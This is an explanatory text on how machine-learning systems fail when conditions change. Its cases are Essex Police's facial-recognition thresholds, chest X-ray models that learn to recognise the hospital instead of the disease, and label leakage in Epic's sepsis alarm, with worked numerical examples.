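Thresholds caused another problem for Essex Police, a British force that began regularly using live facial recognition in August 2024. Cameras scan a crowd, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people who are wanted, missing or at risk. If a similarity score is above the threshold, the system alerts officers.

In a 2025 impact assessment, Essex Police said that it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to make false alerts about equally common across groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of a different company's algorithm. Essex Police used Corsight's software, but the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, had tested NEC's, which London's Metropolitan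 Police and South Wales Police used.

A threshold can't be carried over in this way, because each developer scores matches on its own scale. Grother's presentation gives the scores from several algorithms that compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from Idemia gave 6,803.72 and one from Paravision gave 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match. An old NEC algorithm gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but was too low to count as a match. Even if 0.6 was a fair threshold for NEC's software, that was no evidence that it was fair for Corsight's.

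The assessment also cited one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. That rate is low, but one false alert is too few to show whether the risk differs between groups.

The force later commissioned two tests of the software it actually used, one from the University of Cambridge and one from NPL. Cambridge found a statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but NPL did not. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), both found that the software was best at identifying Black men.

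| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Participants passing the cameras during a deployment in Essex | Footage that NPL had used in 2022 to test the software of two other forces |
| Watchlist members identified, threshold 55 | 50.7% overall | 86% of white men, 94% of Black men |
| Ethnic difference | Statistically significant | Not statistically significant |

Cambridge tested the whole system in use. *Police force stops using facial recognition tech* (Stevens, 2026) reports that nearly 200 people took part. The force's own cameras, the light that day and how people moved through the street all affected the result, so it may not apply to other streets or weather. NPL ran recorded footage through Corsight's algorithm. It had used the same footage to test NEC's, so it could compare the two algorithms on equal terms, but it learned less about how Essex's cameras would perform.

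The conditions evidently made a big difference. At the same threshold, the system found about half of the people it should have found in Cambridge's test, but at least 86% of those in each demographic group in NPL's test.

NPL's finding of "no significant difference" is also weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may sound. The gap between Black and white men was 8 percentage points, and whether a gap of that size is statistically significant depends on how many people were tested. A simple comparison of 94% with 86% would just miss the usual standard for significance with 100 men in each group, but would easily meet it with 200. NPL's analysis was more complex, but its results also depend on sample size.

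The two tests might have detected the same underlying difference. Suppose similarity scores in each group follow a bell curve, with Black men's scores about half a standard deviation higher. In conditions where the system finds 86% of white men, it would find about 94% of Black men, and where it finds only 50% of white men, it would find about 68% of Black men. The gap grows from 8 points to 18, although the difference in scores is unchanged, because in easy conditions nearly everyone is already above the threshold. The two studies could differ for other reasons, but this illustration shows why a test on easier footage can make a system look fairer than it will be on the street.

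The Essex system was more likely to recognise people on the watchlist if they were Black, the opposite of what one might expect from *Gender Shades*. Whether that is an advantage depends on why someone is on the list. Matt Bland, who co-wrote the Cambridge report, told Liberty Investigates for *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. The same difference might help police find a missing person who is Black.

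Neither test shows why the difference exists. Corsight might have trained on many Black faces, the watchlist photographs might have varied in quality, or the lighting might have suited some people better than others. Both studies found that the surroundings affected how well the system identified people, but neither changed the training data, so their results do not distinguish between these causes.

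The main public concern has been that innocent people could be wrongly picked out. Essex Police says that neither study found evidence of this disproportionately affecting any group. False alerts were very rare in both studies. In NPL's test, which used a watchlist of 18,000, they occurred for about one face in 5,700. But when errors are this rare, differences between groups are hard to detect. Liberty Investigates mentions only six misidentified people in the Cambridge test, too few to support a conclusion either way.

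Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results and asked for advice from the police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor. He advised against a threshold above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and against one below 50 except in unusual circumstances. The force settled on 55. It says data from its past deployments show no disparity in what happened after an alert. Those data can't be used to resolve Cambridge's concern, because the system produces no alert when it fails to recognise someone. The force also doesn't routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't calculate from its own records what share of each group the system misses.

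Corsight has since told Essex Police that it has changed its software to reduce the disparity. If the force uses the new version, both tests were of an algorithm it no longer runs, and it will need another test to know whether 55 is still a suitable threshold.

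## Chest X-rays that revealed the hospital

Equipment affects medical images, just as the cameras and lighting in Essex affected how often the software recognised people. Hospitals differ in their scanners, settings and routines, and these differences leave traces in X-rays that a model can use to identify the hospital. This becomes a problem when developers pool X-rays from several hospitals and a disease is more common at one of them, because identifying the hospital then helps the model predict the disease.

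Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 40% of A's patients and 10% of B's have pneumonia. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung shows up in 70% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without it.

| Invented X-rays | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, shadow | 280 | 70 |
| Pneumonia, no shadow | 120 | 30 |
| No pneumonia, shadow | 180 | 270 |
| No pneumonia, no shadow | 420 | 630 |
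| Chance of pneumonia with a shadow | 61% | 21% |
| Chance of pneumonia without a shadow | 22% | 5% |

A model that uses only the shadow has an AUROC of 0.70 at each hospital and on the pooled X-rays. A model that recognises only the hospital also has an AUROC of 0.70 on the pooled X-rays, but 0.50 within each hospital, because it gives every patient there the same score. A model that uses both cues has an AUROC of 0.79 on the pooled X-rays but still 0.70 within each hospital. The pooled AUROC makes this model look better at finding pneumonia than the first one, although it is no better at either hospital.

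The hospital can also matter more than a shadow on the X-ray. A patient at A without a shadow is slightly more likely to have pneumonia (22%) than a patient at B with one (21%). If the model answers "pneumonia" whenever the chance is above 50%, it finds 280 of the 400 cases at A and none of the 100 at B. A model trained only on A's X-rays would answer "pneumonia" for every shadow and find 70% of the cases at both hospitals. Adding B's X-rays to the training data therefore raises average accuracy from 70% to 80%, but lowers worst-group accuracy from 70% to zero.

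The model still ranks patients within hospital B as well as before, so a threshold of 20% there would recover the 70 cases with a shadow. Correcting the model would be harder at a third hospital with some scanners like A's and some like B's, because the model would rank patients there partly by scanner.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in real X-rays. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Mount Sinai's figure was so high partly because most of its X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology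 department. Its labels also counted pneumonia when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

The researchers trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of NIH's test X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The small metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were strong clues, but covering them would not have stopped the network from identifying the source. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per X-ray were each enough on their own for the network to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

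They also trained pneumonia detectors on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table shows their AUROC on test X-rays from each source.

| Training X-rays | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The detector trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test X-rays, but only 0.733 on NIH's and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861.

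Zech and colleagues emphasise that this detector did significantly worse in Indiana than on the pooled test, but that is mainly a reason to distrust the pooled score. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either detector trained on a single source. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the ranking of the three detectors there is uncertain, but these results don't suggest that pooling made the detector worse at a new hospital.

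To test whether the difference in disease frequency was responsible, the researchers built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
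| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two hospitals differed in disease frequency, the better the detector did on the pooled test of new X-rays from both. When the frequencies were equal, it did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. This is strong evidence that the difference in frequency inflated the pooled scores, because the researchers changed only that difference and kept the dataset size, the hospitals and the overall frequency fixed. It also supports the claim that matched data help with tracing, although the researchers matched the two training hospitals to each other rather than matching the training data to real use.

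The evidence that the shortcut did harm in Indiana is weaker. Scores there were lowest for models trained on the two datasets with the most pneumonia at Mount Sinai, but there were so few cases that the margins of error were wide. The plausible range was 0.55 to 0.73 for the score of 0.641, and 0.65 to 0.82 for the score of 0.732.

Training a model at the one hospital that will use it doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network could tell whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Only when the researchers looked through the images afterwards did they discover that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital had stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and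 white inverted. An engineer who knew only that all the X-rays came from Mount Sinai might have thought they matched the conditions in which the model would be used there.

Performance can also differ between two datasets from one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability of a deep learning model*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on the dataset used to develop it and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. The second dataset extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so the patients and the disease may have changed as well as the images.

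### COVID-19 detectors without a fair comparison

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients to train detectors on. Many took what they could find online and added X-rays without COVID-19 from large older archives. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined the consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt a typical dataset from 408 positive X-rays, which others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used. The NIH X-rays dated from 1992 to 2015, so none could show COVID-19.

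In this dataset, every difference between the two sources perfectly predicts whether a patient has COVID-19. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that such data let a model learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. Reweighting can't help because two of the four groups are empty. The NIH source has no patients with COVID-19, and the other source has no X-rays from patients without it. Methods that force a model to ignore the source also fail, because a model can't fit the labels without distinguishing the sources.

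DeGrave and colleagues trained detectors the way earlier studies had, then tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance. Detectors trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on new X-rays from the same dataset but poorly on the American and online ones. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be a better training set because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. However, the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

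A drop in performance at a new site can have causes other than shortcuts, and the researchers tested some of them. Simpler networks showed a similar drop, so model size probably did not cause it. The meaning of the labels also differed. A published X-ray of COVID-19 usually shows signs of disease, whereas a Spanish patient with a positive laboratory test counted as positive even if the lungs looked normal. When DeGrave and colleagues counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop remained.

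To identify the cues the detectors used, the researchers first made heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. They then trained a pair of networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. The redrawn lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the data contained real signs of disease. But the networks also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually classified the redrawn images the opposite way, which suggests the changes covered most of what the detectors relied on.

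Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the detector's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These individual examples show that the detectors used cues with no medical meaning, but not how large the effect usually was.

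External validation can miss such cues if they also work at the new site. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' position in the image differed between positives and negatives in both of their datasets. They concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the detectors' remaining performance in Spain depended on position.

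*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to check COVID-19 datasets for particular shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. A "detective" is a network that responds to one property, such as sharpness. If it can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains a shortcut. Tests with detectives revealed shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three was from BIMCV, the Spanish project that also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positives. Perhaps its X-rays created a shortcut only when combined with negatives from elsewhere, though they may also contain shortcuts that these detectives miss.

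### Adding a second hospital

The COVID-19 datasets were an extreme case. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a more ordinary one, in which a developer has X-rays from one hospital, plans to use the model there and at a second hospital, and adds training data from the second.

The researchers used four public collections of chest X-rays, including NIH's, and treated each as a hospital. They trained models to detect nine labels, such as pneumonia and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). For each label, they trained one model on a single hospital's X-rays and another on those plus a second hospital's, then tested both on new X-rays from the two hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and compared the models by their accuracy in the worst of these four groups. Repeating this for every label and every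 choice of first and second hospital gave 108 comparisons.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of them (43%). This seems to conflict with Zech and colleagues' table, where pooling barely changed the AUROC within each hospital, but the invented example shows how both results can be true. If a model lowers its scores for every patient at a hospital where disease is rare, the patients' ranking stays the same, but more sick patients fall below the threshold.

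Worst-group accuracy can drop even if a model doesn't recognise the hospital, because adding many healthy patients makes disease rarer in the training data, which can make the model less likely to diagnose it anywhere. Compton and colleagues therefore checked which groups' accuracy rose and which fell. A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut should do better on sick patients where disease is common and healthy patients where it is rare, and worse on the other two groups. Accuracy changed this way in 37 of the 47 cases. If the models had simply become less likely to diagnose disease, accuracy would have improved on healthy patients at both hospitals, so this is fairly good evidence that most of the harm came from the shortcut.

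Compton and colleagues took the internal representations of networks trained only to detect disease and fitted a simple classifier to them to identify the hospital. The classifier could tell any two of the four hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied none of the network's training data. The same representations predicted disease with only 70–80% accuracy. A network trained on the central 8-by-8 pixels of each X-ray, about a thousandth of the image, picked the right hospital out of the four 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Cropping out markers and borders would therefore not remove the information that identifies the hospital.

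Adding data from another hospital was more likely to do harm when the disease was rarer there than at the original hospital. The extra data nearly always helped with cardiomegaly but often made pneumonia detection worse, although the hospitals differed a lot in how common both conditions were. Compton and colleagues suggest that this is because pneumonia is harder to see, so a model gains more from detecting which hospital an X-ray came from. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia. Many of the comparisons therefore involved models too unreliable for clinical use, and adjusting the classification threshold might change the pattern.

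Some of the improvement from adding data came from having more images, which partly hid the harm. When Compton and colleagues randomly removed X-rays so that the pooled dataset was no larger than the original, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons instead of 43%.

### What equal disease frequencies repaired

The obvious fix is to make the disease equally common in the data from each hospital. Compton and colleagues did this by keeping all the X-rays from the hospital where the disease was more common and discarding those of healthy patients from the other. In the invented example, this means discarding 750 of hospital B's 900 patients without pneumonia. A patient with a shadow then has a 61% chance of pneumonia at either hospital, and the model again finds 70% of the cases at each.

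In the real data, balancing helped in most cases where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, but it didn't always make that data worth adding.

| Effect of the second hospital before balancing | Comparisons | Effect of balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy fell | 47 | Better than unbalanced in 45; better than the single hospital in 33 |
| Worst-group accuracy did not fall | 61 | Worse than unbalanced in 26 |

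In 14 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had made the model worse, the balanced model was still worse than the single-hospital model. Across all 108 comparisons, the balanced model was worse 27% of the time, or in about 29 cases. This implies that in about 15 cases the second hospital's data had helped until balancing removed the benefit.

Having less training data explains part of this. When Compton and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, the balanced model was worse than the single-hospital model in only 16% of comparisons. They balanced the data only by discarding X-rays, so reweighting might have worked better. They also chose when to stop training without looking at worst-group accuracy, and that choice mattered more than the training method in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments.

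Balancing can also fail for a theoretical reason. When the disease is equally common in each hospital's training images, knowing the hospital does not by itself help a model predict the disease, but it may still help in combination with the rest of the image. Suppose a pale smear on an X-ray can come either from disease or from hospital A's old scanner. If other details suggest that the X-ray came from hospital B, the smear is more likely to come from disease. A model that learns this still depends on the hospital, and may misread smears from a third hospital's scanner.

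Compton and colleagues cite a theory that this can happen when the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the models for that label also revealed the hospital least reliably, with 93% accuracy compared with 99% for others. This fits the theory, but atelectasis is only one of nine labels.

This result complicates the case for matching training data to real use. Adding the second hospital's X-rays made the training data more like the data in use, and a developer who looked only at average accuracy could easily have been satisfied. The researchers found the harm when they separated patients by hospital and diagnosis. Equalising the disease's frequency across the hospitals' training data removed much of the harm, although it made the disease more common in one hospital's data than it was among that hospital's patients.

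### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Researchers have not yet solved the problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason that a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models. The paper offers free software that summarises a collection of X-rays and suggests which ones a person should inspect before training. Such a check might have revealed Mount Sinai's inverted X-rays sooner.

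Another approach changes the model. Müller and Berens (2026) compared several such methods in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. One task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They selected training data in which the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. Another task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. In that task, artificial image noise predicted the answer equally often.

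Most of the methods reduce each image to four numbers. The model predicts the disease from two of them and the shortcut feature from the other two. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × dependence between the two pairs

where λ sets how heavily to penalise dependence. The aim is to keep information about sex, for example, out of the numbers that determine the diagnosis. The methods differ mainly in how they measure dependence. Distance correlation calculates it directly from the numbers, while MINE trains an extra network to estimate it. Adversarial training instead penalises the model if a second classifier can recognise the shortcut feature from its internal representation.

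Müller and Berens also tried rebalancing, both alone and combined with these methods. Rebalancing repeats images from the rare groups. The table gives AUROC on the standard test images and on an "inverted" test, where the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong answer.

| Method | Effusion, standard | Effusion, inverted | Drusen, standard | Drusen, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
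| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Models trained the ordinary way did slightly worse than chance on inverted X-rays. Rebalancing alone fixed most of this, and the more complex methods did no better on effusion, given the variation between training runs. Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation, but the evidence that this beats rebalancing alone comes mostly from the eye scans, where the shortcut was artificial and rebalancing alone gave very uneven results.

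The combination did remove more information about the shortcut. After ordinary training, a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the two disease numbers 85% of the time. Rebalancing reduced this to 67% and the combination to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The leftover information in the rebalanced model did little harm on these tests, but it might do more if conditions changed again. MINE was about as effective as the combination, but took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays instead of three.

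To use these methods, someone must name the shortcut and label it in every training image. Müller and Berens also caution that a model may learn a different shortcut when it can no longer use the first, and they did not test the methods on hospital source, which a model can recognise from a few pixels. In their training data, 5% of the images contradicted the shortcut. The early COVID-19 datasets had no such images, so their makers would first have needed X-rays of patients with and without the disease from the same hospitals.

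## A sepsis alarm retrained at each hospital

A model trained on pooled data from several hospitals can learn to rely on clues about which hospital the data came from instead of signs of the disease. An alternative is to train a separate version on the records of each hospital that will use it. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, originally used a single formula for its sepsis alarm at every hospital. Since 2022 it has offered a version that each hospital can retrain on its own records.

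In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Treatment works best when it starts early, but the early signs are vague, so hospitals want software that raises the alarm before staff would notice sepsis themselves.

### One formula for every hospital

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. The model is a logistic regression, which estimates a risk p from

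log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is an item in the patient's record, such as whether anyone has ordered antibiotics, and each w is a weight that Epic fitted in training. Every hospital got the same weights. According to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), Epic fitted them to pooled records from three healthcare organisations that it has not named.

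In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote an independent evaluation of the model, described how Epic had labelled the training records. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The labels therefore recorded the sepsis that doctors had noticed, at the time they noticed it. Epic probably labelled patients as free of sepsis if nobody had recognised that they had it.

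### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports Singh's evaluation, which covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. None of the model's training data came from there. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

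With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The flagged patients included 183 with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alarm could help most, and they made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

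Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76–0.83. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two groups had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. It is therefore unclear from the lower score alone whether the difference came from the move to a new hospital, as with the COVID-19 detectors tested in Spain, from the change in definition, or from both.

A later study, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, used more than 800,000 patient visits from 2020 to 2022 to examine why performance varied across nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. How common sepsis is doesn't by itself affect AUROC, so the link with frequency probably reflects something else about those hospitals. The researchers suggest that sepsis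 is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients. Nine hospitals are too few to separate three characteristics that tend to occur together, but if the researchers are right, local training can bring only limited improvement, because a hospital's own records won't make ambiguous cases clear.

Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, later combined these results with others in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 across 922,754 cases. They estimated that 99.7% of the variation in the results came from real differences between studies and hospitals rather than chance. A hospital can therefore learn little from the average about how well the model will perform there.

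### Orders that reveal what doctors suspect

Kamran and colleagues studied the model at Michigan again, this time measuring how well it did before doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took four kinds of order as signs that staff already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They then calculated the model's performance three times, each time counting fewer of its scores.

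| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model, hospital and patient group stayed the same, but the results at Michigan varied depending on which scores the researchers counted. Epic's own figures of 0.76–0.83 fall within the range of those results, which makes it much less likely that the new hospital was the main reason for the model's poor result in 2021.

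The last row matters most to a doctor. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. When an alert comes after the order, staff already suspect sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says she suspects that the health records encode clinicians' suspicions of sepsis. Researchers call it label leakage when information about the answer gets into a model's inputs by a route that is no help in real use. The horse Clever Hans had a similar advantage when his questioner knew the answer. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and Epic had used the clinician's intervention to set the time of onset, so the model could learn this cue and its training labels strongly rewarded doing so.

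Leakage probably explains only part of the decline, because less information is available early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders in their records at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues allowed for this by building a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. When they excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, its AUROC dropped from 0.60 to 0.51, and that of Epic's model dropped from 0.62 to 0.47. The simple model lost 0.09 without using orders, so reliance on orders might account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost.

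The researchers scored each stay by the highest score the patient had received up to the relevant time, which may also have exaggerated the contrast. Lichtner (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, points out that longer stays tend to produce higher maximum scores by chance. At Michigan, patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and other patients for 86, which would make the model look better in the first row. In the second row the effect is reversed, because patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours.

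The study is good evidence that the alarm gave Michigan's doctors little useful warning, but weaker evidence about how much of the problem came from the orders.

### Why local records would contain the same fault

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis. Its doctors order antibiotics for 45 of the 50 and for 95 of the other 950. Over the whole stay, a model whose only input is whether anyone has ordered antibiotics has an AUROC of 0.90. Sepsis is present in 5% of all patients but 32% of those with an order, so training will give orders a large weight. But before anyone has ordered antibiotics, the model gives all 1,000 patients the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

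A second hospital retrains the model on its own records. Its doctors are more cautious and order antibiotics for 190 of the 950 patients without sepsis. A patient there with an antibiotic order has a 19% chance of sepsis, so retraining will reduce the weight the model gives to an order. The new weight is right for that hospital's doctors, but the order still appears only after they have acted.

Records from the second hospital would match its patients, equipment and habits. But they would also include what happened after doctors suspected sepsis, and the alarm is useful only before then. To fix this mismatch, a developer would have to train on each record as it stood before the first order, or leave the orders out of the inputs. A separate problem is that if doctors at a hospital miss a certain kind of case, its records will label those patients as free of sepsis. Adding more of the same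 records won't correct those labels.

### A version that hospitals can retrain

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. Epic designed the new version using records from three health systems. A hospital can use this general version or train the model further on its own past patients.

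For version 2, Epic also replaced the billing codes in the training labels with Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. This is closer to what doctors mean by sepsis, but the labels still depend partly on doctors' judgement. Software that applies Sepsis-3 to medical records normally counts an infection as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it still leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

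*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned version 2 on their own records. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65–0.84 and version 2 had 0.82–0.92, and version 2 was better at every site. The table shows the results for version 2.

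| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

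Excluding scores given after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered version 2's AUROC by only 0.01–0.03. This suggests that version 2 depends much less on doctors' orders than version 1 did. The new labels and inputs are a more likely reason than local training, because the example of the two hospitals gives no reason to expect local training to have this effect. However, the study can't separate the effects of these changes.

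Performance still differed between sites after local training. The two health systems with the lowest AUROCs, Michigan and Oregon, consisted only of large specialist hospitals, where patients are sicker and more sepsis begins after admission. This is consistent with the nine-hospital study's findings for version 1. The thresholds also varied too much for one hospital to copy another's. For example, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Essex Police similarly could not safely borrow a threshold from different face recognition software.

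Even the 60% figure is generous, because it excludes some sepsis cases. Version 2 does not give reliable scores in the first hour without blood count results, so the researchers, on Epic's advice, excluded patients who met the criteria in that hour without those results. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught about 42% of all cases.

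The comparison between versions also favours version 2 in some ways. The researchers judged both by Sepsis-3, which Epic had trained only version 2 to predict. Version 2 also produced the alerts that staff saw. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders could help a borderline patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, making the alert appear correct. This effect was probably small, because the frequency of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch.

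### False alarms at Mass General Brigham

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. They showed no one the model's scores, so alerts could not influence doctors. Epic supplied the design and the list of inputs, and the hospitals trained the model on about 250,000 of their own visits from early 2023. The test covered 198,494 visits between March and August 2024.

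The researchers compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis. Besides Sepsis-3, they used SEP-1, on which the US government bases its reporting of hospital quality, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use to track how common sepsis is.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
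| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. It caught 82% of the cases but flagged 21% of all visits, or about 42,000, of which some 37,000 did not involve sepsis. No threshold produced alerts that were right more than half the time.

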